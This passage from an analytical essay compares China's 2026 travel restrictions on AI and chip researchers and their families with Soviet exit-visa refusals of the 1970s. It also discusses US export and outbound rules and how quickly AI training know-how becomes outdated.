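Cheng Xiezhong of the China University of Political Science and Law, an academic who supports the official position, wrote on the Justice Ministry's website that spelling out the grounds for exit bans was necessary and urgent for national security, according to the Taiwanese paper United Daily News (2026). He has a point about clarity, since published grounds are better than unpublished ones. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said the terms could be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and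 that outsiders would learn how China applies them only from actual cases.

### Families

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips. Its sources said the executives' work was "paramount to state security". Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. The sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone already on the list.

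*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) is a Bloomberg story that ran in both The Business Times and Business Standard, so the two versions count as one source. The story treats the family rule as separate from the September regulation. Song and Guan likewise find that the regulation does not automatically restrict relatives.

The sources did not explain how children's travel could leak chip designs, and the restriction is more likely meant to ensure that executives who go abroad have family to return to. Soviet officials seem to have reasoned this way when they offered to send Polikanov to CERN without his wife and daughter. Chinese officials may also fear that a spouse abroad could receive money or documents, though nobody has reported them giving this reason.

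### The United States

American proposals on AI staff would mostly restrict the work they do for foreign developers. Since October 2022, Commerce Department rules have required American citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill of May 2024, would have let the department control what Americans do abroad in support of certain AI systems. A committee approved it, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop Americans from advancing AI in China.

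Under any of these rules, an American researcher could still fly to Beijing. He would commit an offence only when he started the banned work, as a former intelligence officer does if he advises a prohibited government.

The United States also restricts foreign citizens' access to technology inside its borders. Under its export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive on foreign nationals' access to models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer. These rules limit what people can learn but do not stop them from leaving with what they already know.

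The dispute in America is therefore mainly about whom to let in. Supporters of exclusion argue that a researcher with parents in China can be pressured, however honest he is. Bloomberg's report on families strengthens that argument, since Beijing apparently regards relatives as a means of control. Background checks can reveal past contacts with a foreign government, but not whether it will later threaten a researcher's family.

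Supporters of vetting reply that a ban based on nationality treats everyone in a group as dangerous, regardless of what each person knows or does. The Supreme Court made the same objection to the law denying passports to Communists. Exclusion would also deprive American institutions of many of their best researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied papers from a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of top-tier researchers at American institutions had been undergraduates in China, slightly more than had been undergraduates in the United States. However, vetting tends to expand, as the Soviet clearance system showed.

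The United States made two mistakes with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. It revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, and when he then tried to go home, it barred him from leaving for five years because of what he knew. It let him go in 1955 during talks with China over American prisoners, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

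There is no known public proposal to bar departing AI researchers from leaving the United States. In Taiwan, however, the law has since 2022 required people who work on government-funded key technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China, including for a time after they leave the job. The rule does not apply to travel elsewhere.

### Point by point with Soviet practice

The table sets the Soviet refusals of the 1970s beside the Chinese regulation and the approvals that Bloomberg described.

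| | Soviet emigration refusals, 1970s | China: technology ground, 2026 | China: reported approvals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OVIR, after objections from the employer or KGB | Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | "Relevant authorities", not named |
| Known criteria | None published | Published, but broad | None published; importance to the country, by report |
| Time limit | None | None stated | None reported |
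| Written reasons | Usually none | Required, with a security exception | None reported |
| Appeal | None; could reapply | Reconsideration or court | None reported |
| Family | Often refused too | Not covered | Some spouses and children need approval |

On paper, the regulation clearly protects people better than OVIR did. A person must have broken a rule, and he can normally expect a document to take to a lawyer. The Moscow engineer with form 2 clearance had neither protection. The Soviet Union reached a similar standard only with its 1991 law, although that law also set a five-year limit, which the Chinese technology ground lacks.

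The reported approvals are much closer to Soviet practice. They most resemble the party commission's vetting of conference trips, because they apply to people still in their jobs and a refusal can cover a single trip. Someone who gets no approval can't easily tell whether he has lost this trip or all future ones. Zhores Medvedev was in the same position in the 1960s.

Soviet refuseniks usually lost their posts, whereas a DeepSeek researcher in China who is denied permission to travel presumably keeps his. Bloomberg does not describe any dismissals. Keeping researchers employed is more rational than firing them if Beijing wants their skills. It also makes the restrictions easier to enforce quietly, since a researcher with a good job has more to lose by complaining.

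China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but, unlike the Soviet Union, has never ratified it, so a Chinese engineer has an even weaker claim under it than a refusenik had.

### How long AI knowledge lasts

The case for controls is strongest for people who know unpublished methods. Reading a paper is rarely enough to reproduce a leading model. A senior researcher also knows which data helped, which training runs failed and how the team recovered, and he can pass this on in conversation. If the government can act only after he does so, it can punish him but can't recover the secret. When a whole team moves abroad, as Manus did, its former country may lose a product along with the knowledge.

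Much of this knowledge goes out of date quickly, however. The draft export list starts restricting some models at 2 trillion parameters, and in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion. Many of the lessons from the smaller models will not carry over to the larger ones. A researcher who left a laboratory two years ago mostly knows outdated methods. Meiman's bomb calculations could still have helped a beginner after thirty years, but a training recipe from 2024 probably won't stay useful for that long.

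According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies also won users and trust by publishing their models' weights (the trained parameters) and architectures. The draft list exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain. A travel ban on a researcher whose main work is public would protect only the part the employer kept secret.

Some secrets stay sensitive for longer than a training recipe does. A founder may know where his company gets its chips, what work it does for the army, or how to break into its systems. These are good reasons to restrict particular people for a limited time, but not to ban them from leaving indefinitely. A government could set the limit in months for knowledge of training methods and in years for knowledge of military work.

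A researcher's skill does not go out of date as secrets do. A researcher can leave old methods behind, learn a new employer's in a few weeks and be as useful as ever. Qian's secrets aged during his five years in California, but he could still build missiles afterwards. A government that fears losing skill has no reason to let a waiting period end, and Bloomberg's account of how Beijing chooses whom to restrict suggests that skill is at least part of what it wants to keep.

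Controls of this kind may also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg noted that they could make ambitious engineers choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. A 24-year-old with a good degree is not yet on any list and has a reason to leave before doing work that would put him on one. Soviet engineers who hoped to emigrate had a similar reason to avoid secret work, but they still needed an exit visa, whereas a young Chinese graduate usually needs only a passport, a foreign visa and a job offer.
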